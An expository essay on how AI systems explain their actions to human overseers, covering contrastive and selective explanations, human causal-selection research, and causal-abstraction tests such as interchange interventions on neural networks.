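| Who asks | The foil | Fact restored | Explanation |
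|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | Drive to the rock and sample it | Battery above 75% | Sampling needs more than 75% charge, and resetting at the lander provides it. |
| Engineer | Drive to the rock, charge from the solar cells and sample it | Solar panels active | Charging from the cells needs active panels, and these are inactive. |

The rover has the same plan in both cases. A fixed setting for "beginner" or "expert" could also produce two explanations, but it wouldn't identify which of the many technical facts this engineer had missed.

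### Finding the cheapest facts

The size of an explanation is the number of changes it makes to the user's model. A fact that appears in the definitions of many actions takes more changes to explain than one that appears in a single definition.

The search is simple with one foil, because a single missing precondition is enough to make a plan fail, so the smallest explanation is always one fact. It gets harder when there are several foils, since different facts may be needed to defeat different foils. Deciding whether *k* facts are enough is NP-complete, which means that a proposed set is quick to check but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The proof starts from the set cover problem, which is to find the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. Here the foils are the items, and each fact is a set containing the foils it defeats.

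A greedy search finds a good explanation, but not always the best one. At each step it picks the fact with the lowest cost per foil defeated, counting only foils not yet defeated. Suppose there are four foils. Fact A defeats foils 1 and 2 at a cost of 4, fact B defeats 3 and 4 at a cost of 4, and fact C defeats 2 and 3 at a cost of 3. The best explanation is A and B, with a total cost of 8. The greedy search picks C first, because it costs 1.5 per foil while A and B each cost 2. It then needs both A and B to defeat foils 1 and 4, which brings the total to 11.

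Sreedharan and colleagues state that the greedy cost is at most ln *k* times the lowest possible cost, where *k* is now the largest number of foils that any one fact defeats. This can't be quite right, since the limit would be zero when *k* is 1. The usual limit for set cover is 1 + ln *k*, which allows up to about 13.5 in the invented case.

In practice the loss was small. The tests covered 30 problems in each of five standard planning domains. The smallest increase in cost was in a satellite domain with four foils, where the greedy search produced explanations that cost about 1.4% more than the cheapest ones and took about 68% less time than an exhaustive search. In the other four domains, the explanations cost about 4% to 7% more and took 40% to 76% less time. With only one foil, the explanations cost the same, and the greedy search was slower in three of the five domains.

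The explanations were also much smaller than the full model. In the rover domain with one foil, the average explanation changed about 3.6 things in the user's model, whereas restoring every deleted fact would have changed about 169.

### When the foil is better than the plan

The method looks for a reason why the foil fails, but sometimes the foil works. The 2021 version handles foils that work but cost more than the agent's plan. It restores facts until the user can see the extra cost. If the foil is as good as the agent's plan or better, no set of facts will show that it fails or costs more. For an overseer this would be the most valuable result, because it means the agent should have done something else. An oversight system ought to report it plainly.

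The user may also know something missing from the agent's model. Sreedharan and colleagues allow for users with false beliefs, but they assume that every fact in the user's model is also in the robot's. A planner whose model didn't include Washington residency couldn't cite it. A more basic problem is that agents built on language models don't normally plan from an explicit list of preconditions and effects. Someone would have to build such a model of the task and then show that it matches how the agent chose its actions.

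### Do abstract explanations help people?

Sreedharan and colleagues also ran a user study with 28 students at Arizona State University. Each student had up to five minutes to complete a puzzle game that involved pushing a box to a target. A switch had to be on before the box would move, but nobody told the students this or any other precondition. Whenever they tried an impossible move, the game explained why it had failed. Half the students saw the full game state, every precondition and the entire model. The other half saw an abstract version containing only one of the failed preconditions, plus any they had already seen after earlier mistakes.

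The group with abstract explanations finished in 163.5 seconds on average, compared with 200.9 for the other group. Their workload was also lower, averaging 8.4 compared with 10.1 on a standard questionnaire with 20-point scales. Most of the workload difference came from mental demand, but they rated their own performance as worse.

The study gives some evidence that people work more easily with less detail, but it didn't test the method's way of choosing the level. To keep waiting times equal between the groups, the researchers skipped the search and picked a failed precondition at random. The abstract explanations were also shorter, so the study can't show whether the level or the length made the difference. The study also didn't measure error detection. The students were trying to learn the rules of a game from explanations that were always correct. An overseer may be checking a system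 that has got the rules wrong, and could finish faster by missing the mistake.

### Shorter answers from goal-based agents

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, tests contrastive answers more directly. BDI (belief, desire and intention) agents choose actions from a tree of goals in which some branches list steps to carry out and others list options to choose between. An agent's reasons for an action are its goals, its beliefs about what is possible, and its preferences among the options.

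One example is an agent that wants coffee. It can use the free machine in the kitchen, which requires a staff card, use a colleague's machine if she is in her office, or buy coffee from a shop. The agent fetches its own staff card and goes to the kitchen. A full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six parts:

- it had the goal of getting kitchen coffee
- it had its own card
- a staff card was available
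- the colleague, Ann, was not in her office
- it preferred its own card to someone else's
- it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee

If the question is "why your own card instead of a colleague's?", the only parts of the explanation that remain are that the agent had its own card and preferred to use it. The algorithm finds the point in the tree where the action and the foil separate, and drops goals and conditions that apply to both. It also drops the preconditions of earlier actions, on the assumption that someone who asks about this action found nothing surprising before it.

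Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees to measure how much shorter contrastive answers are than full ones. Once the full answer had more than about ten parts, the typical contrastive answer stayed roughly the same length, no matter how long the full one was. This makes contrastive answers useful for overseeing agents with long histories, where a full answer would be unreadable.

In the accompanying survey, each participant saw full explanations, contrastive explanations or none for a robot making pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone. Winikoff analysed 104 responses. Median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 out of 5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17. Both differences were statistically significant. However, the contrastive group was no more likely to think the level of detail was about right. When participants saw both versions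 side by side, they preferred the contrastive one in two of the six scenarios and the full one in two others, and showed no significant preference in the other two.

Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who saw no explanation were more confident that the system had acted correctly than people who saw the full explanation. Winikoff suggests that long or complicated explanations may reduce confidence.

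The systems in these scenarios behaved properly, so more trust was an improvement. If a system were faulty, the same increase would be overreliance, and the survey can't show whether contrastive answers would help people notice the fault. Winikoff cites an earlier study of automated driving, by Omeiza and colleagues, whose result is closer to what overseers need. People who received contrastive explanations were better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss than people who received ordinary ones, though they understood the system no better.

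### Causes that the action and the foil share

A contrastive explanation is short because it omits whatever the action and the foil have in common, but a shared cause can still be decisive.

The family that expected $183 learns that the agent estimated the youth price, corrects it, and accepts the new figure. But both figures used non-resident prices. Suppose, for illustration, that residents pay $5 less per ticket. The family needs twelve tickets, so the real saving is $60 lower, at $123. The explanation correctly accounted for the $12 gap but left a $60 error in place. A better-written answer to the same question wouldn't have helped, because the residency assumption didn't contribute to the difference between $171 and $183.

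Something similar seems to have happened in Winikoff's survey. In one scenario the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation compared this with throwing it in the air. Both methods require the pancake to be ready to flip, so the explanation didn't mention that it was ready. Participants preferred the full explanation here. Winikoff thinks this may be because they had never considered throwing the pancake, and recommends letting users state the foil themselves.

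When the user doesn't state a foil, Winikoff's algorithm can consider every available foil and keep any reason that matters for at least one of them. This restores many shared causes but makes the answer longer. The available foils are only those in the agent's own tree, so if the designer never included asking the family where they live as an option, no comparison will include it.

### One reason where there were two

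An explanation can also rule out a foil by giving one sufficient reason and leaving out another. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a rover that returns to base before going to observe a sandstorm. It might explain that it has to drop off its samples, or that its motors need recalibrating after every 20 miles. They consider both reasons equally valid, and suggest that a mission controller may find the one about samples easier to understand, while an engineer may prefer the one about motors.

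But a controller who hears only about the samples might decide that the storm is more important and tell the rover to keep them on board. The rover would still have to go back for its motors, and might miss the storm. The controller needed both reasons to decide which obstacle to remove.

The lattice method routinely makes this omission. For a single foil, it always selects a one-fact explanation, so the program never gives a second reason unprompted. It also selects the fact that changes the user's model least, whether or not that fact bears on what the user will do next. A selection criterion based on the value of information would take the controller's options into account and might justify the longer answer.

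People often give more than one reason when they explain why one plan is better than another. For *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, a 2026 planning conference paper, Krarup, Coles and colleagues asked 20 people to explain why changing a plan made it slower or impossible, and collected 160 explanations. They then took each condition that people cited, deleted it from the planning problem, and checked whether the two plans became equally good. By this standard, 94% of the explanations used at least one abstraction. That share is less impressive than it looks, because almost any reason that cites a condition of the task counts. The researchers had expected each explanation to use a single abstraction, but of the 151 that used any, 80 used two or more.

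Some of the reasons people gave were poor. Of the 265 abstractions, 60% removed the whole difference between the plans, but 18% (48) were irrelevant. In a satellite task, for example, several people blamed the time needed to switch on and calibrate a second instrument, although this happened alongside other work and caused no delay.

In another task, the 20 people explained why a large, unrefrigerated truck couldn't deliver some meat before it spoiled. Sixteen mentioned that the truck was too heavy for a bridge on the shorter route. Lifting the weight limit would have made the delivery possible, but the plan would still have been slower than the original. Refrigerating the truck would have removed the whole difference between the plans, but only ten people mentioned the lack of refrigeration. An agent that copied how people explain plans would therefore copy their mistakes. People also leave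 causes out because they prefer to name unusual ones.

### Asking again

One reply to both problems is that the overseer can ask another question. The controller can ask why the rover doesn't keep its samples and go straight to the storm, and the answer then has to mention the motors. The family can ask why the agent used non-resident prices rather than resident ones, so that the residency assumption is what differs between the two options rather than something they share.

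This reply is quite strong for the lattice method. Once an explanation has ruled out a foil, no later explanation can make it workable again, and each answer restores at least one fact the user was missing. A user missing five facts will therefore run out of workable foils after at most five answers. Several short explanations could then be easier to follow than one long explanation that covered everything, and the user would choose the order.

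However, the reply depends on the overseer knowing what to ask. Someone who has never heard that Washington residents pay a different price has no reason to ask about it. Besch and Gerstenberg link why-questions to surprise, and a wrong figure that looks reasonable doesn't surprise anyone. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, four of the twelve participants tended to check an answer only if something in it looked unlikely or incorrect. Contrastive explanation therefore works best for errors that look odd, and an overseer could miss the others because nothing prompts a question.

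The agent can help by raising the alternative itself. In the aquarium task from the same study, the agent estimated the youth price in six runs, and only three of those participants noticed. Of the two who noticed the residency assumption, one noticed because Magentic-UI mentioned it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

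## Which causes get named

A precise question narrows down the causes an explanation has to mention, but several usually remain. People explaining everyday events also have more causes than they need, and they name one or two. Psychologists call this causal selection. Selection comes after working out what the causes were. Someone can know that a forest fire needed both a lit match and oxygen and still say that the match caused it.

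A selective explanation names a few of an action's many causes. If AI systems select causes the way people do, overseers will hear about some kinds of cause far more often than others.

### What people tend to pick

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) surveys more than 250 social science publications for people who design AI explanations, and reports that people tend to prefer unusual causes. In one study, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky told participants about a Mr Jones, who died when a truck hit his car. In one version he had taken an unusual route home, and in another he had taken his normal route but left a little early. Asked to complete a sentence beginning "if only", participants who read the first version tended to change the route, and those who read the second tended to change the time. The story is a few paragraphs long, but the psychologist Denis Hilton counted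 over 20 events and 30 causes in it.

Hilton and Ben Slugoski turned this preference into a theory that people explain an event by citing the conditions that were abnormal. Faulty seals are a better explanation of the 1986 Challenger disaster than oxygen in the atmosphere, because oxygen is present at every shuttle launch.

People also favour deliberate acts. Vittorio Girotto and colleagues described a Mr Bianchi, who came home late and found his wife dying. He had stopped at a bar, and three things outside his control, such as heavy traffic, had also delayed him. Participants overwhelmingly imagined him not stopping at the bar, wherever the stop came in the sequence and whether or not it was unusual for him. In a similar experiment by Rachel McCloy and Ruth Byrne, several of the delays were deliberate, and participants were more likely to blame the ones they thought inappropriate, such as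 stopping for a burger.

The evidence that people prefer recent causes to distant ones is weaker. Dale Miller and Saku Gunasegaram asked participants to imagine being a teacher choosing exam questions. Participants chose easier questions if the students had already studied than if they had not yet started, apparently because they expected more blame when the teacher's choice came last. But Hilton and colleagues found little preference for the later of two causes when both were of the same type. They also varied how water had got onto an icy road before an accident, and participants rated deliberate spraying the best explanation, an accidental spill the next best and a storm the worst.

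The causes people name also depend on whether the action succeeded. John Leddo and colleagues found that "Fred was hungry" seems a better explanation of Fred's trip to a restaurant than "Fred had money in his pocket". When an action fails, people pay more attention to missing preconditions, such as not having enough money. This complicates oversight because an agent that reports a wrong total appears to have succeeded, so an explanation in the human style would cite its goal and leave out the missing price.

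### A formula for causal strength

Quillien (2020), in *When do we think that X caused Y?*, accounts for the effects of normality with a single measure. His idea is that people look for causes that would bring about the effect in a wide range of circumstances. They imagine many ways the situation could have gone, in proportion to how likely each one is. In each of these they change the candidate cause *C* and see how much the effect *E* changes. The score is

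*k* = average of (Δ*E* / Δ*C*) × (σ(*C*) / σ(*E*)),

where Δ means the size of a change and σ is the standard deviation across the imagined situations. Including the standard deviations means that the units don't matter. If *E* has no influence on *C*, and nothing else influences both of them, *k* is simply the correlation between *C* and *E*.

In an invented example, an agent gives a wrong total only if the youth price is missing from the page (probability 0.1) and the agent has permission to estimate (probability 0.9). The two conditions are independent, so the error occurs in 9% of runs. Both conditions held in this run.

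A missing price produces the error whenever the agent has permission to estimate, so its average effect is 0.9. Permission produces the error only when the price is missing, so its average effect is 0.1. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no variable with probability *p* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which comes to 0.3 for each cause and about 0.286 for the error. The scores are:

- missing price: 0.9 × 0.3 / 0.286 ≈ 0.94
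- permission to estimate: 0.1 × 0.3 / 0.286 ≈ 0.10

The model therefore predicts that people will name the missing price. The overseer, however, can't edit the aquarium's website but can easily tell the agent to stop estimating.

The missing price scores higher because *k* reflects how reliably a cause would produce the error. But an overseer wants to prevent the error, and removing either cause would cut the error rate from 9% to zero, so the two are equally good targets. A measure of responsibility by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, which Miller describes, also gives a tie. A cause scores 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. Here *N* is zero for both causes, so both score 1. A sensible tiebreaker would then be which cause the overseer can change.

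Quillien suggests that someone who wants to bring about a result should generally act on the highest-scoring cause. That is good advice for a person who doesn't know the state of the system and can act on any part of it, but this overseer knows that both causes were present and controls only one of them. Hearing about the missing price is still somewhat useful, because the family can phone the ticket desk and correct this total, but it doesn't help with the next website that has a missing price.

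### Why standing causes drop out

When an effect needs two independent causes, the rarer one always gets the higher score. The table shows how the aquarium scores change with the probability of permission when the price is still missing 10% of the time.

| Probability that the agent has permission | Score for missing price | Score for permission |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.10 |
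| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.03 |

As permission becomes universal, its score falls towards zero. This is a serious problem for oversight, because a default that applies in every run can cause the same error repeatedly and still seem too ordinary to mention.

The ranking reverses when either cause is enough on its own. Suppose the total is wrong if the agent misreads a price (probability 0.1) or uses the wrong residency status (probability 0.9), and in this run the agent did both. The misread price now scores 0.10 and the wrong status 0.94. An overseer who heard only about the residency status would correct it and still have a wrong total.

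The main evidence for the model comes from experiments by Adam Morris and colleagues, in which a man, Joe, draws a ball from each of two boxes. The experimenters varied the share of winning balls in each box, and participants rated how much Joe's first draw caused him to win a dollar. When Joe needed both balls to win, the average ratings correlated at 0.89 with the predictions of the best version of Quillien's model, higher than for any rival model. When either ball was enough, the model tied with three others.

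Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, later added the assumption that people imagine alternatives close to what actually happened. A variable in an imagined situation keeps its actual value with probability *s* and otherwise gets a new value at random. A value of *s* = 0.73 best fit their new experiments. In the aquarium example, this raises the score for permission to 0.28 and leaves the score for the missing price at about 0.95, so the missing price still scores higher.

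Quillien acknowledges that if Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first, the model still counts Billy's rock as a partial cause of the bottle breaking. Applied to an agent, the model could count a faulty step as a cause even if the agent never used its output. The model also covers only how usual a cause is. People might well name the permission if they thought of it as a developer's decision, since Girotto's participants picked the deliberate act even when it wasn't unusual.

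### Should AI explanations copy people?

Miller thinks the way people explain things to each other is a good starting point for AI explanations. He cites Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle, who argue that people attribute human traits to artificial agents and so will expect explanations in the terms they use for human behaviour. Such explanations would be familiar and short, and could leave out whatever listeners can fill in for themselves.

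Familiarity helps when the aim is to make sense of an event. But an overseer has to find out whether something went wrong, and Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Selective Explanations* that people rarely explain things to help others find flaws in the explainer. The preference for unusual causes still helps catch one-off faults, such as a page that failed to load, but it works much less well for faults in how someone has set up the agent. Quillien himself warns about this kind of blind spot in a Medical Xpress article (2020), saying that people who intuitively feel that oxygen doesn't matter to a fire may ignore important factors.

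Perspective can add to the problem. When Kahneman and Tversky asked participants to imagine being relatives of the truck driver rather than of Mr Jones, they more often changed something the driver had done. An explanation told from the agent's point of view may similarly draw attention to the agent's actions and away from the person who chose its settings.

Brevity is useful, but people can prefer a simple explanation even when the evidence favors a more complex one. Stephen Read and Amy Marcus-Newhall told participants about a woman who had gained weight and felt tired and sick. Participants preferred the single explanation that she was pregnant to a combination of three causes. In a similar experiment, Tania Lombrozo told participants how common each disease was, and many still chose a single cause when a combination was more likely. An overseer with the same preference might accept an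 explanation that names one cause for an error that had three.

An experiment by Todd Kulesza and colleagues suggests that leaving causes out can also waste time. They gave people song recommendations with explanations that varied in soundness (whether they were correct) and completeness (whether they covered all the causes). People understood the system most accurately when explanations were both sound and complete, although these took more effort. They liked sound but incomplete explanations least, and asked for clarification more often when given them. Kulesza and colleagues concluded that completeness mattered more than soundness. That ranking is risky for oversight, where a false explanation could lead an overseer to approve a bad action, but the result is evidence against assuming that a short, true explanation is enough.

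The evidence on whether listeners fill in the causes an explanation leaves out is mainly about speakers. Slugoski and colleagues gave participants a police report about George, who had assaulted someone in a school fight, and asked them to explain the assault to another person. That person supposedly knew about George, about the circumstances of the fight, or about neither. Participants chose causes they thought the other person didn't know. This shows that people adapt their explanations to a listener, but it doesn't show that listeners fill the gaps correctly. A Seattle family that hears nothing about residency will probably assume the agent used resident prices.

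Slugoski's result does suggest a better way to copy people. It indicates that human explainers go by what the listener would find unusual, so the probabilities in the calculation should be the overseer's own expectations. If the family thinks there is only a 5% chance that an agent is allowed to make up prices, the first row of the table applies and the permission ranks first. It is hard, though, to find out what a particular overseer expects.

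### Selecting with human input

Lai and colleagues built a system that learns what its users consider worth mentioning. Their framework allows for prioritising reasons that the user thinks bear on the task (relevance), reasons that the user would find surprising (abnormality), or reasons that someone could change (changeability). In the aquarium example, changeability would favour the permission to estimate. However, their experiments tested only relevance.

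People judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, with help from a classifier. Lai and colleagues trained the classifier on only 200 reviews so that it would make mistakes, and it was right about 85% of the time. A standard explanation method, LIME, highlighted the ten words that contributed most to each prediction. For the selective version, people first indicated which words mattered in ten sample reviews. A second, simpler model learned from their answers and greyed out highlighted words that people would probably consider irrelevant.

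In the first experiment, 118 participants saw either the original explanations or selective ones based on their own input. Accuracy and overreliance did not differ significantly between the groups. All participants judged the same 20 reviews, and their mistakes were concentrated in two of those reviews.

The second experiment had 161 participants and used pooled input from participants in the first. Some participants got a random sample of reviews in which half of the classifier's predictions were wrong. In this group, selective explanations raised accuracy from 74.6% to 81.8%. Overreliance, the share of wrong predictions that participants accepted, fell from 44.4% to 31.5%. Participants who got the original 20 reviews again showed no significant improvement.

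This is some of the best evidence that selection can help people catch errors, but the benefit depends on conditions that may not hold for agents. Most adults can tell which words in a review express an opinion. Among wrong predictions, greying out the other words raised the share of highlighted words supporting the correct answer from 35.9% to 43.5%, so the useful evidence stood out more. But an overseer who has never heard of resident prices can't tell the system that residency is relevant.

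The greyed-out words also stayed on the screen, so the experiment doesn't show that removing causes altogether is safe. Lai and colleagues warn that hiding them would lose information about how the model works. In one review, the classifier had treated "this" and "to" as signs of a negative opinion. Someone judging the review can ignore those words, but to someone responsible for the classifier they are evidence of a fault. For debugging, Lai and colleagues recommend selecting for abnormality instead, by asking which features the model should not be using.

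### Selecting by simulation

A self-driving car can rerun its own situation many times, which makes it possible to apply Quillien's idea directly. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, did this with a system called CEMA. Suppose a passenger asks why the car changed lanes. CEMA then:

1. goes back to a moment before the lane change
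2. simulates 100 ways that traffic could have developed from there
3. records whether the car changed lanes in each simulation
4. ranks the actions of other vehicles by how well they predict the lane change

CEMA finds the car's purpose by comparing the simulations with and without the lane change on measures such as travel time and collisions. It gives the passenger one cause at a time, starting with the goal and moving to the events behind it. In one test, it first answered that changing lanes would shorten the journey. When asked why, it cited the slower vehicle ahead, and when asked why that vehicle would be slower, it answered that the vehicle would brake and turn right.

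The causes CEMA identified matched expert explanations in four driving scenarios. It still identified the main causes in a version of one scenario that had 20 vehicles and 180 candidate features.

Gyevnar and colleagues then asked 200 survey participants to rate a mixture of CEMA's explanations and ones written by people on a five-point scale. The human explanations scored 0.16 points lower on average, which was not significant, but a significant 0.22 points lower when CEMA's explanations weren't labeled as such. Participants who answered questions about trust after reading the explanations also reported slightly more trust in self-driving cars than those who answered beforehand. Since everyone read both kinds, the increase can't be attributed to CEMA's explanations alone.

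As in Winikoff's survey, the system behaved properly, so participants had no faults to find. CEMA might also fail to reveal some faults, because it can cite only the features on its list, which cover the motion of vehicles and what the car's planner tries to optimise. It wouldn't mention a dirty camera, for example, or that the planner gives too much weight to saving time, though a passenger might become suspicious of the planner after hearing "it shortens the journey" often enough.

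In *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, Merhout and Inclezan (2026) select causes by the harm an action avoided. They apply this method to a program that schedules hospital nurses under 20 written rules. Breaking a rule adds penalty points. For example, putting one nurse on a night shift that needs three adds 5 points plus 2 for the missing nurses, while splitting up a nurse's days off adds 3. When someone asks about an assignment, the program works out a schedule without it and checks for new penalties. It might then explain that the alternative would have left a shift understaffed.

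This ties the choice of cause to consequences someone has already judged important, which is a better basis for oversight than how unusual a cause is. But an explanation like this always defends the decision. A manager who hears what the schedule avoided may not learn which other rule it broke, and the method can't cite a harm that no rule covers.

### What language models mention

A language model learns to select causes from explanations that people have written, without being programmed to. In *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024) looked for signs of this in GPT-4's answers to 200 instructions. Three raters checked each answer, and at least two of them found an explanation in 137 of the answers. Of these, 79 listed contributing factors, which Kunz and Kuhlmann took as a sign of selectivity, and 86 contained illustrations such as examples. The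 raters judged none of the explanations to be misleading.

That last result gives overseers limited reassurance. Most of the explanations that listed factors were answers to requests for facts or suggestions, and none concerned an agent's own actions. The raters also assessed only what the explanations contained, so the study doesn't show which causes GPT-4 left out or whether any of them were important.

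More recent work has mostly tested how language models infer causes. In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) gave people and four models problems in which two causes share one effect, as the missing price and the permission do. The people and models judged how likely one of the three events was, given information about the others. GPT-4o and Claude came closest to the correct pattern, including "explaining away", or lowering the probability of one cause after learning that the other was present. Gemini-Pro and GPT-3.5 did not do this. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) extends the comparison with people to more than 20 models.

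In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025), language models judged health scenarios in which a supposed cause had no connection to the outcome. Their answers varied widely, and they did not consistently identify the two as unrelated. A model that makes this mistake about its own task could name something that wasn't a cause, and no rule for selecting among causes would correct that.

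None of these studies tests which cause a model will mention when it knows several. A researcher could adapt Morris's casino experiment by telling a model how often prices are missing and how often agents have permission to estimate, varying the two rates, and asking it to explain a wrong total in one sentence. If the model stopped mentioning the permission as it became more common, its explanations would share people's tendency to leave out common causes.

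## When a high-level description is true of a neural network

An explanation can name a sensible cause and still describe a computation that never happened. Suppose a tool reports that the model priced the aquarium tickets by adding the two adult prices and then the child's. This is a claim at what Marr called the algorithmic level, but a neural network is a long series of calculations on lists of numbers. None of those numbers is labelled "adult prices", so it isn't obvious what would make the claim true.

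Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers can measure every number in a neural network and change any of them exactly, which nobody can do with a brain or the weather. But a full list of those numbers wouldn't help a person understand the network, and a readable explanation may be a "just-so" story unconnected to what the network does. The theory of causal abstraction sets out when a simple algorithm truly describes a complicated system. Roughly, the algorithm must correctly predict what the system does when left alone and what it would do if someone changed it partway through a run.

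### Swapping a partial sum

Suppose an algorithm adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, by first computing the partial sum *S* = *a* + *b* and then outputting *S* + *c*. On 1, 2, 3 the partial sum is 3 and the output is 6. On 4, 5, 6 the partial sum is 9 and the output is 15. If we run it on 1, 2, 3 again but replace the partial sum with the 9 from the other run, the output is 9 + 3 = 12.

To test whether a network works this way, researchers pick a part that they think holds *S*. They run the network on 4, 5, 6 and record the numbers in that part. Then they run it on 1, 2, 3, overwrite the same part with the recorded numbers, and let the rest of the network run as usual. If the part does the job of *S*, the network should also output 12. Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention, and Stanford AI Lab introduces it with a very similar sum.

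An older method, probing, trains a small program to read a quantity such as *S* from the network's internal numbers. A probe can succeed even if the network never uses that quantity. The swap is a better test because the output changes correctly only if later parts of the network use what the researchers put in.

One swap isn't enough, though, because a network that added the numbers in a different order would also output 12 with these inputs. A second source input, 4, 6, 9, distinguishes the possibilities.

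| What the swapped part holds | Output for 1, 2, 3 with the part from 4, 5, 6 | Output for 1, 2, 3 with the part from 4, 6, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 9 + 3 = 12 | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| *b* + *c* | 1 + 11 = 12 | 1 + 15 = 16 |
| *a* + *c* | 2 + 10 = 12 | 2 + 13 = 15 |
| the whole sum | 15 | 19 |

The general condition covers every permitted change. Let *L* be the low-level system, *H* the high-level algorithm, and *i* a change that someone makes to *L*. The algorithm is an exact description if

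τ(Run(*L*, *i*)) = Run(*H*, ω(*i*)),

where ω translates a change to the network into a change to the algorithm, and τ translates the network's state into the algorithm's. In words, changing the network and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the change and making it in the algorithm.

Real networks rarely meet this condition exactly, so researchers use a score, interchange intervention accuracy:

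IIA = (1/|*D*|) Σ 1[*N*(*b*, *s*) = *A*(*b*, *s*)].

Here *D* is a set of pairs of inputs, and |*D*| is the number of pairs. *N*(*b*, *s*) is the network's output on the base input *b* after a swap from the source input *s*, and *A*(*b*, *s*) is the algorithm's output after the matching swap. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't, so the score is the share of swaps on which they agree.

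A score means little unless the reader knows which swaps it includes. For example, swapping the partial sum from 2, 1, 7 into a run on 1, 2, 3 replaces a 3 with a 3, so the network passes even if the chosen part does nothing. If a task has only two possible answers, a score of 50% may also be no better than chance.

### Finding the matching part

Networks often spread a quantity over many neurons, the units that each hold one number. In an invented example, a network adds three numbers, and *S* is the sum of the first two and *c* is the third. One neuron holds 2*S* + *c*, another holds *S* − 2*c*, and later layers compute the total from them. On 1, 2, 3 the neurons hold 9 and −3, and the output is 6. On 4, 5, 6 they hold 24 and −3. Replacing *S* in the first run with its value from the second should give 9 + 3 = 12. Copying over only the first neuron's value gives 15, and copying over only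 the second's leaves the output at 6. But *S* can be recovered from the two neurons together, as (2 × first + second)/5. Changing *S* to 9 while keeping *c* at 3 sets the neurons to 21 and 3, and the output is 12.

This recombination is a linear map, which means it only multiplies the neurons' values by fixed amounts and adds them up, much like rotating the axes of a graph. Most current work searches for such maps by training them so that as many swaps as possible give the predicted result.

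Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, tested several high-level descriptions of GPT-2 small, a language model they had trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. Up to the fourth of its twelve layers, the three numbers were still separate. By layer 11, only the total was left. In between, the description that the network adds the first two numbers and then the third scored better than the other two orders, though it was never fully accurate. It probably scored better because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no access to the third number while processing the second. The only description that scored perfectly at every layer was that the network adds all three numbers at once, which is trivially true and gives no information about the order.

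Pîslar and colleagues point out that if 70% of swaps succeed, the description "the model first added the first two numbers" could be mostly right about GPT-2 or completely misleading. They therefore use different descriptions for different inputs, and fall back on the trivial one where nothing else fits. They measure the strength of the combined description as the share of inputs for which it is non-trivial. A stronger description covers more inputs, so it has more chances to be wrong.

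In their second task, which had 64 possible logic problems, no single description in the comparisons they highlight was perfectly accurate on more than half of the inputs. One combination of two descriptions covered 75% of the inputs, and another covered 88%. An explanation tool could likewise state which cases its description covers and that it has none for the rest. This would be less convenient for overseers, but they would know when to rely on the description.

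### Can any network fit any algorithm?

The main objection to causal abstraction is that a complicated enough map can make a false description pass. Suppose a network has memorised all 1,000 sums of three numbers from 1 to 10 in a table whose rows are in random order. Given 1, 2, 3, it goes to the right row, say row 618, and reads off 6 without adding anything.

Now suppose the map can include a full list of which row belongs to which sum. To replace the partial sum 3 with 9, the map looks for a row whose first two numbers add to 9 and whose third is 3, such as the row for 4, 5, 3. The network then outputs the answer in that row, 12. It will pass every other swap too, even though the map does all the adding.

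Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a general version of this. If there is no limit on the map, any algorithm that solves a task is an accurate description of any network that solves it, given some fairly mild conditions:

- it is possible to list the inputs one by one, as it is for text
- every layer of the network preserves all the information in the input
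- every layer has some state that leads to each possible output
- the network is large enough to have a separate place for each step of the algorithm

The theorem only establishes that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train such maps. One task was to decide whether two pairs of objects are both matching or both non-matching. With linear maps, the algorithm that first compares the objects within each pair fitted the early layers of a small network much better than the third. With more complicated maps, it fitted every layer almost perfectly, so the results no longer indicated where the comparison took place. Even on an untrained network with random settings, the most complicated map scored over 80%.

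The second task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The researchers tested four sizes of the language model Pythia. Only the two larger ones learn the task. The algorithm being tested checks the order in which the names appear and picks one accordingly. With complicated maps, this algorithm fitted untrained models of all four sizes perfectly. A tool that allowed such maps could report to an overseer that a network had checked the order of the names when the network couldn't do the task.

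### Restricting the map and testing new cases

One reply is to allow only simple maps. No linear map could unscramble a table with its rows in random order, so the memorising network would fail. Results from Sutter and colleagues offer some support for this restriction. In the largest Pythia model they tested, complicated maps scored almost perfectly throughout training, while the score for linear maps rose roughly as the model learned the task. They find this suggestive but say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so a linear map can perform some of the computation itself.

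The restriction could also rule out true descriptions, because networks don't necessarily store information linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, cite small networks that store sequences of symbols in a clearly non-linear way, though they know of no such case in a large pretrained language model. It also isn't obvious what counts as simple. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes an addition mechanism in the language model Llama 3.1 8B that works with numbers arranged in circles. A circle needs at least two dimensions, so a search for one direction per quantity would miss it.

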